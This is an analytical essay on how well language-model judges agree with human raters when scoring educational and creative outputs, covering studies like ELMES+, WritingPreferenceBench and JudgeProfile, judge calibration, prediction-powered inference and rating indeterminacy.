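Bi and colleagues don't say whether this query was one of the ten in the test. If it was, and raters judged each query equally often, it accounted for a tenth of the comparisons between the two trained students. The expert's student won at least 97% of all the comparisons, so even if all the rest were on this query, its wrong explanation got at least 70% of the votes there. The raters may have missed the error, or noticed it and still preferred the explanation. A win rate measures what raters prefer, which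 can differ from what a child learns, and Bi and colleagues didn't test any children.

### Checking the automatic grader

Wei and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in ELMES. Their software can export answers for people to rate, but they don't report using this feature. A slightly later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest overall score in their comparison of 12 models, which could reflect its quality, the judge's self-preference, or both.

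In the later ELMES+ study, Liu and colleagues did compare judges with people. Eleven experts graded answers from four models without knowing which model had written them, and four judges graded the same answers. These were the average scores for explanations, with InnoSpark being a model specialised for education:

| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | InnoSpark | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
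| Experts | 4.50 | 4.26 | 3.93 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | 4.24 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.48 | 4.10 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.35 | 3.89 | 3.67 | 3.77 |

Every judge ranked the experts' favourite model first, and every judge reversed the experts' order for one pair of models below it. The experts' scores for the best and worst models were 1.11 points apart, while the judges' scores were only 0.32 to 0.68 points apart.

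The disagreement was much greater on guided tutoring. Gemini misread the problem and explained something else. The experts gave it low marks for relevance but an average of 3.94, the second highest of the four models. Claude gave it 1.58, GPT-4.1 gave it 1.57, and Gemini gave itself 4.01. Liu and colleagues say that judges mostly shift all the scores up or down without changing the ranking, but here Claude and GPT-4.1 ranked the experts' second choice last.

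The judge closest to the experts was therefore Gemini, which had failed to notice its own mistake. A developer who cares most about accuracy might prefer Claude's grade, even though it agrees less with people. (Three of the experts' four averages for tutoring also appear, identical to the third decimal, among their averages for lesson plans. This is probably a copying error, so the lesson-plan comparison isn't usable.)

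### Comparing texts without mistakes

Many tests of judges mix taste with correctness. If one answer contains an obvious error, a judge can agree with people about which is better without sharing their taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which is designed to remove such clues. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, including stories, poems, advertisements and speeches.

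Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts had no large difference in length or similar giveaway.

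Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The 14 general language models averaged 53.9%, and seven reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers, averaged about 58%. The four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7%, while the three that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65%. One of those three, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, had the best result in both languages, with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

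Reasoning alone doesn't explain that result. A closely related reward model of the same size also reasons first, but it got only 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. Among the general models, OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, got 68.7%.

The average of 53.9% also combines very different judges. A score of 68.7% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance. In Chinese, o3 got only 42.0% of 600 pairs right, about four standard errors below 50%, apparently because it favored something in the texts that people tended to dislike. Using such a judge in a pipeline search would do more harm than using random scores.

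*Beyond Correctness* also stresses how much judges' accuracy varies by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of English poetry pairs and 34.8% of script pairs. These percentages are consistent with samples of 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, which are too small for reliable estimates. A judge's accuracy probably varies by genre, but less than these extremes suggest.

### When both answers are acceptable

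Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, studied votes on 10,794 everyday questions that needed creativity or practical advice but no technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of cases. Two other people reviewed a sample of 50 and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

Seven reward models predicted the users' choices with average accuracies of 60.0% to 68.7%. A higher score on a benchmark that emphasises correctness didn't guarantee better predictions. One model scored 12.8 points higher than another on that benchmark, but their accuracies on the everyday questions were 62.1% and 62.3%.

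Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer. The reasons for the winning and losing answers were much alike, because some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. These preferences can reverse a model's rank. Of 12 language models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for depth and last for conciseness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last for depth and first for conciseness.

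Judges were much more accurate when they were given the reasons for a user's choice. On one set of questions, these reasons raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.5% to 86.2%. Part of this gain is artificial, because GPT-4o wrote the reasons after reading both answers. But the result suggests that a judge's difficulty is often in identifying which standard to apply.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer in a pair and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and humour. The judges' overall choices matched the reference labels 66.48% of the time. Some of these labels came from AI models or benchmark rules, so the figure doesn't measure only agreement with people.

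When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons included in the analysis. In one example, 19 judges compared two home workouts. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. The 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

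Much of the disagreement thus comes from how judges weigh the attributes. Gemma 3, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Reweighting the attributes using reference labels raised average agreement to 71.97%. But judges also differ on factual accuracy, not just taste. Those that made different overall choices agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

In the decimetre task, two teachers could agree that one explanation asks more questions and another gives a clearer answer, and still disagree about which to use. A confused child might need the questions, while a child who has forgotten the number might need the answer. AutoSynth settles such conflicts by weighting its measures equally, without a teacher's input on which matter most.

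### Newer results

Recent studies of judges in education report fairly high agreement with people. *ELBench* (2026) had people grade 300 open-ended answers to educational tasks. Weighted kappa averaged 0.856 between pairs of annotators and was 0.83 between the judge and the human labels. The researchers had picked this judge from several candidates for its high agreement, so 0.83 is probably a little too high if they used the same 300 answers to choose the judge.

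In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with tutoring experience and a language-model judge scored replies to mathematics students. The judge's rankings correlated with the people's at 0.71 for overall quality and 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for usefulness. This is worrying for a pipeline search, because a judge that measures kindness better than usefulness could push the explanations towards more encouragement.

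Judges agree less with people on creative work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge with people on stories by human writers. The rank correlation between them (Kendall's tau) exceeded 0.30 on only one of 11 subjective qualities, elaboration, which is easier to measure because it depends partly on length and detail. Without ties, a tau of 0.30 means that the judge and the people put 65% of pairs in the same order.

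Judges' agreement with people on research ideas falls in between. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two annotators about originality in roughly 72% of 60 comparisons.

Asking about creativity directly may be part of the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to be assistants. When asked which of two stories was more creative, every assistant model failed a basic competence check that both base models passed. Some assistant models kept choosing the same answer position even when the text was scrambled, which suggests that a "creativity" score can measure something other than creativity.

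Judges also tend to be more generous where a criterion is vague. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had three judges and 12 people assess explanations of software failures. The judges and the people agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. They agreed less on brevity, where the judges passed about 90% of the explanations, more than the people did. However, the people never agreed unanimously on brevity among themselves.

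### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Disagreement between people limits how accurate any judge can be. Suppose 70% of teachers prefer explanation A to explanation B. A judge that picks A will agree with a randomly chosen teacher 70% of the time, and no judge can do better without knowing something about that teacher. Two randomly chosen teachers agree even less often:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

The judge can therefore agree with teachers more often than they agree with each other, just by predicting the majority opinion. Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement on subjective tasks. That can be true even if the judge is no better than a typical teacher at recognising good explanations.

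Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which people labelling preferences agreed only 70% to 80% of the time. With 70% agreement, a judge's best possible accuracy is between 70% and 82%. It is 70% if people are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, and 82% if the majority is the same size on every pair. The best reward model's accuracy of 68.7% may therefore be close to the limit for a judge that knows nothing about the user.

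Disagreement among annotators isn't enough to explain the low scores on WritingPreferenceBench. At least two of three annotators supported each label, so annotators matched the labels at least 67% of the time on average. They had an advantage because their own votes determined the labels, but the general judges' 53.9% is still well below that.

Averaging many people makes the standard more reliable but hides their differences. Liu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 to 0.89 for their 11 experts, which describes the reliability of the panel's average. The usual formula relates it to r, the average correlation between two individual experts:

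$$\alpha = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

With K = 11 experts, an alpha of 0.88 implies an average correlation between experts of r = 0.40. The panel's average is reliable, but one expert's scores would be a poor predictor of another's. A judge that matched the average perfectly could still disagree with the teacher who will use the data.

### Why good average agreement isn't enough for a search

Most agreement figures come from sets that contain both good and bad answers. In a search, the judge has to compare candidates that are all fairly good, which is harder.

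Suppose pipelines vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.75. If both are normally distributed and independent, the judge's scores correlate 0.80 with true quality, and the judge picks the better of two random pipelines about 80% of the time. Late in the search, only good pipelines remain, and the standard deviation of their quality might be just 0.2 points. With errors of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.26 and the judge picks the better pipeline only 58% of the time.

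Similarly, in AutoSynth's main results, the automatic score matched the raters' judgment that both trained students beat the untrained model, where the scores differed by 0.51 to 1.07 points, but not their comparison of the two trained students, where the scores differed by 0.07.

*ANVIL* (2026) found a similar contrast with teaching analogies. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.2's agreement with experts was moderate, at 0.66 for one quality and 0.67 for another (1 is perfect agreement). When the question was only whether an analogy was adequate, agreement rose to 1.00 and 0.81. The test also included deliberately bad analogies, which are easier to recognise than slightly weaker ones.

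Common measures of agreement can hide this problem. The version of kappa in *ELBench* weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. A judge can therefore score well by avoiding large mistakes, even if it often gets small differences wrong.

Choosing the best of several candidates is even harder than choosing between two, because the judge fails if it scores any other candidate above the best one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow different people's preferences. On writing tasks, one reward model picked the right answer from a pair 67.7% of the time. Reward models of the same type reached only 45.2% when they had to pick it from several.

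A judge like this could still help AutoSynth reject pipelines that produce confused or badly written explanations. Picking the best of the final three is a separate task, and the relevant evidence would be how well the judge agrees with teachers on explanations from those three pipelines.

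## What a small amount of human input adds

People can help a pipeline search by writing the task description, correcting the first pipeline, approving the criteria, calibrating the judge or checking the winning pipeline. AutoSynth clearly uses only the first two, which take the least time but do not correct the judge's errors.

### AutoSynth's first half hour

The expert reviews AutoSynth's first pipeline and samples, and comments on whether they are correct, whether they fit the request and how they could be better. The review ends once the program runs and its output looks reasonable.

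A senior educational technology researcher built the expert-designed pipelines by analysing each task, writing the prompts and code, grading samples by hand and revising, which took five to seven hours. AutoSynth takes 30 minutes, 90% to 93% less time, but it did not match the expert pipelines' quality in the human win rates.

Bi and colleagues also ran AutoSynth without the half hour of human comments. They report that the comments raised the automatic score by 0.14 to 0.19 points on three of four tasks, but that the version without them did slightly better on the fourth, contextualised problems. The table meant to show these results instead repeats the figures from the test of AutoSynth's two scores, so readers can't check the gains there.

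The numbers in the text are at least consistent with the full system's scores. By those numbers, the version without human help scored between 3.59 and 4.67, trailing the full system by 0.19 on guided problem solving and 0.14 on lesson planning. But the full system also lost on contextualised problems in the other ablations, so luck in its single search could again explain part of the pattern. Like those ablations, this one used only automatic scores.

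Where a person adds a comment may matter as much as what it contains. Suppose a teacher reads the first samples and complains that they contain too many questions for the child. Claude can remove the questions from the first pipeline, but GPT-5 writes its criteria from the task description and the current samples, and Bi and colleagues don't describe passing it the teacher's comments. If GPT-5 then writes a measure that rewards questions, the search may put them back. Adding "the child will read a single reply and cannot answer" to the task description would probably have a more lasting effect, because both models receive the description in every round.

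Approving the criteria would give the teacher more direct control. Bi and colleagues mention that the 30 minutes included "metric validation", but their description of the method includes no such step. A person could hardly have approved all the criteria in that time, because GPT-5 writes new ones in each of 15 to 25 rounds. A teacher could more easily approve a few permanent measures, such as a correct conversion, and let GPT-5 vary the rest. This would work best after the teacher has read some samples, since people often discover what they care about only when they see output.

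### Calibrating the judge

Calibration means adjusting a judge until its grades match people's grades on a set of examples. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the judge that grades code from 1 to 5. In each round, the judge graded 54 code directories, and the results were compared with reference grades:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
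| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 did not improve exact agreement. Round 6 left the rubric unchanged and changed only the order of the score and reasons in the judge's answer. When the judge writes its reasons first, they can influence the score; otherwise, it can write them to fit a score it has already chosen.

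This change takes almost no effort and is worth trying, but the evidence for it is limited. Across 54 directories, the rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is an increase from 23 exact matches to 28, and the original judge already had 25. Wahi ran each version once, with models from a single family. The lower average error makes the improvement more convincing, but another run could show a smaller improvement.

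The reference grades are also weaker than they look, because senior engineers supplied only 15 of them and a language model supplied the other 39. So for most of the benchmark, calibration brought one model's grades closer to another model's.

A judge tuned on 15 directories matched the human grades on 12 of them (80%), but with the same prompt it matched only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If the 15 are the ones the engineers graded, and the judge matched the same 12 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting probably explains much of this gap, but the grades also came from a model instead of engineers. A developer who calibrates a judge on 15 explanations should therefore check it against teachers' grades on other explanations before trusting it.

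### Correcting the judge's average

People's ratings can also correct a judge's average without changing the judge. The method is called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde{s}_j\right)$$

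where s̃ is the judge's score and s is the human rating. The first term averages the judge's scores on N samples. The second uses n further samples, which both the judge and people have rated, to estimate how far the judge's scores are from people's.

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 explanations from one pipeline an average of 4.3. On another 50 explanations, the judge averages 4.4 and teachers average 3.7. The judge overrates those 50 by an average of 0.7 points, so the corrected average for the pipeline is 4.3 − 0.7 = 3.6. This is below the teachers' average of 3.7 because the judge scored the 50 explanations 0.1 points higher than the 1,000, which suggests they were a little better.

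The 50 explanations sent to teachers must be a random sample. If the developer sends only those that look doubtful, the correction will reflect the judge's errors on doubtful explanations rather than on explanations in general.

More judge scores can't remove the uncertainty in the correction. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde{s})}{n}$$

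Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the teachers' ratings 0.7, and the differences between them 0.6. The standard errors would be:

| Explanations scored only by the judge | Explanations teachers also rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None (teachers' average alone) | 50 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.045 |

Adding 150 human ratings nearly halves the error, whereas adding 9,000 judge scores barely changes it. With 50 human ratings, the 95% interval around 3.6 is about 3.4 to 3.8.

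If the judge's scores had no correlation with the teachers', the corrected average would be noisier than the teachers' average alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a way to avoid this, which is to take a weighted average of the corrected average and the teachers' average. In the example, the best weights are about 72% and 28% respectively, which gives an estimate of 3.63 with a standard error of 0.084.

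### When the search has moved on

A correction measured on one pipeline may be wrong for the next. Similarly, Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can differ widely from one model to another, so developers have to estimate it again for each model.

Suppose the search later finds a pipeline whose explanations contain much more praise, and the judge gives them an average of 4.5. Subtracting the old correction of 0.7 gives 3.8, which looks like an improvement on 3.6. But if the judge overrates the new style by 1.0, the true average is 3.5 and the pipeline has become worse. Search makes this problem especially likely because it selects pipelines that the judge overrates.

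Applying the same correction to every pipeline can't change which one ranks highest. It can show whether that pipeline is good enough to use, but choosing between pipelines requires a separate correction for each.

In the worst case, a judge can completely reverse the ranking of the models it scores. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when a weaker model is the judge and its answers serve as the key for several stronger ones. Suppose each stronger model gets right everything the judge does, and more. Whenever a model is right where the judge is wrong, its answer doesn't match the key and it loses a point, so the best model gets the lowest score. A pipeline would likewise score lower if it fixed a wrong conversion that the judge had accepted as correct.

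Teachers could rate only the top three of the 31 pipelines. At 50 explanations per pipeline and a minute per explanation, this would take two and a half hours. Even with AutoSynth's first half hour added, that is less time than the expert spent on either task. But the difference between two corrected averages would have a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap of 0.1 between two of these pipelines would be weak evidence that one is better.

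To check only whether the search improved on the starting pipeline, teachers could compare 50 pairs of explanations, one from the starting pipeline and one from the winning pipeline, without knowing which is which. If they preferred the winning pipeline's explanation in 35 pairs, its win rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%. That would be good evidence that teachers can see an improvement, regardless of the judge's score.

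### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how much human work a judge can save once people's ratings have corrected its bias. They measure the saving with an efficiency factor τ. If τ is 1.5, then 50 human ratings combined with the judge's scores are as informative as 75 ratings alone. For the refined method,

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings on individual samples. In the decimetre example, ρ is 0.54, so even unlimited judge scores could make the 50 ratings worth only 71.

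Their main theorem concerns yes-or-no ratings. Suppose teachers would accept a share b of a pipeline's explanations, and the judge agrees with them on a share A. If A is at least one half and at most b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2. The judge can therefore save at most half of the human ratings, however many explanations it scores. The researchers also prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no other unbiased estimate can do better with the same random samples unless it uses more information about the individual questions.

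High agreement doesn't prevent this. Take 100 explanations, of which teachers accept 90, and three judges that each agree with the teachers on 90:

| Judge's verdicts | What 50 human ratings are worth, at most |
|---|---|
| Rejects all 10 bad explanations and 10 good ones | 90 |
| Rejects 5 bad explanations and 5 good ones | 62 |
| Accepts everything | 50 |

The last judge adds nothing because it never distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one. As a search succeeds, a judge also has to agree with teachers more often to get past the theorem's limit. Once teachers accept 95% of the explanations, a judge could save more than half of the ratings only if it agreed with them more than 95% of the time.

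Experiments with models from 2024 gave similar results. On MT-Bench, where people and GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the highest possible factor stayed below 2 for every model. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it assessed. Dorner and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, these corrections seldom increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. Current judges are much better, but so are the models they assess, and the theorem depends on how the two compare.

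The limit rises to 2/ε if the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it assesses. If teachers reject 10% of the explanations and the judge disagrees with them on only 2%, ε is 0.2, and the judge could in principle make each teacher's rating worth up to ten. A judge this accurate is plausible for conversions, which are easier to check than to explain well, but much less likely when the question is whether an explanation would encourage a struggling child.

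*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, building the judge's error rates into the estimate. The basic relation for a yes-or-no judge is

$$\text{share the judge accepts} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot b + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-b)$$

where TPR is the share of good explanations that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of bad ones it accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of all explanations, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 50%, then b is 89%. If the FPR is really 70%, b is only 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the developer knows the error rates, and learning those usually takes human ratings too. An extension lets the rates differ between groups of outputs, which could help if the judge is more lenient towards some kinds of explanation than others.

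### When more than one rating is reasonable

All these corrections rely on the human rating being right. But a teacher may think an explanation full of questions is suitable for a conversation and unsuitable as a single written reply. If the only question on the form is "Is this suitable?" and it allows one answer, the teacher has to choose between yes and no when both seem reasonable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people and LLM judges choose differently among several reasonable answers. It proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. The marked answers are called a response set.

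Suppose four of ten teachers would mark only "yes", three only "no", and three both. If the form allows one answer and the last three teachers choose "yes", the vote is 7 to 3 in favour. If they choose "no", it is 6 to 4 against. A judge could match the teachers exactly in which answers it accepts and still contradict their majority, just because it chooses differently when both answers are acceptable. With response sets, seven teachers accept "yes" and six accept "no", whichever answer the last three would have chosen on the single-answer form.

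The researchers use these shares directly to compare a judge with the teachers. If repeated runs of the judge accept "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 20%, compared with 70% and 60% for the teachers, the squared differences are (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16, for a total error of 0.20. The developer can then decide what to do with disputed explanations. A developer who has plenty of explanations might discard any that at least half the teachers could reasonably call unsuitable, including this one.

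Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by validating against single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, validating against single answers ranked the best judge of toxic comments seventh.

These results show how large the problem can be, but not how common it is. The datasets contained only people's single answers, so the response sets had to be reconstructed under a range of assumptions. That range was based on how the judges behaved when given both kinds of form, which varied widely. On one task about fluent writing, the chance that a judge that answered "no" would also accept "yes" ranged from 10% to 53%.

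Developers who have already collected a single answer per item can still use those ratings. In the experiments, asking raters for both a single answer and every answer they found reasonable on 100 items was enough to estimate how people choose one answer from several reasonable ones. The judge selected using this estimate was almost as good as the one selected when raters marked every reasonable answer for all items. The method assumes that raters choose in broadly similar ways, and marking every reasonable answer may take them more effort than picking one.

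Guerdan and colleagues recommend fixing the question first where possible. For the third-grader's explanation, the form could ask whether it works as a single written reply, and include "depends on the child" as an option with instructions for when to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the form could let a teacher mark both 3 and 4. Without such changes, some of the earlier 0.7-point correction might reflect how teachers choose between two reasonable grades, and subtracting it would make the corrected average reflect that habit too.
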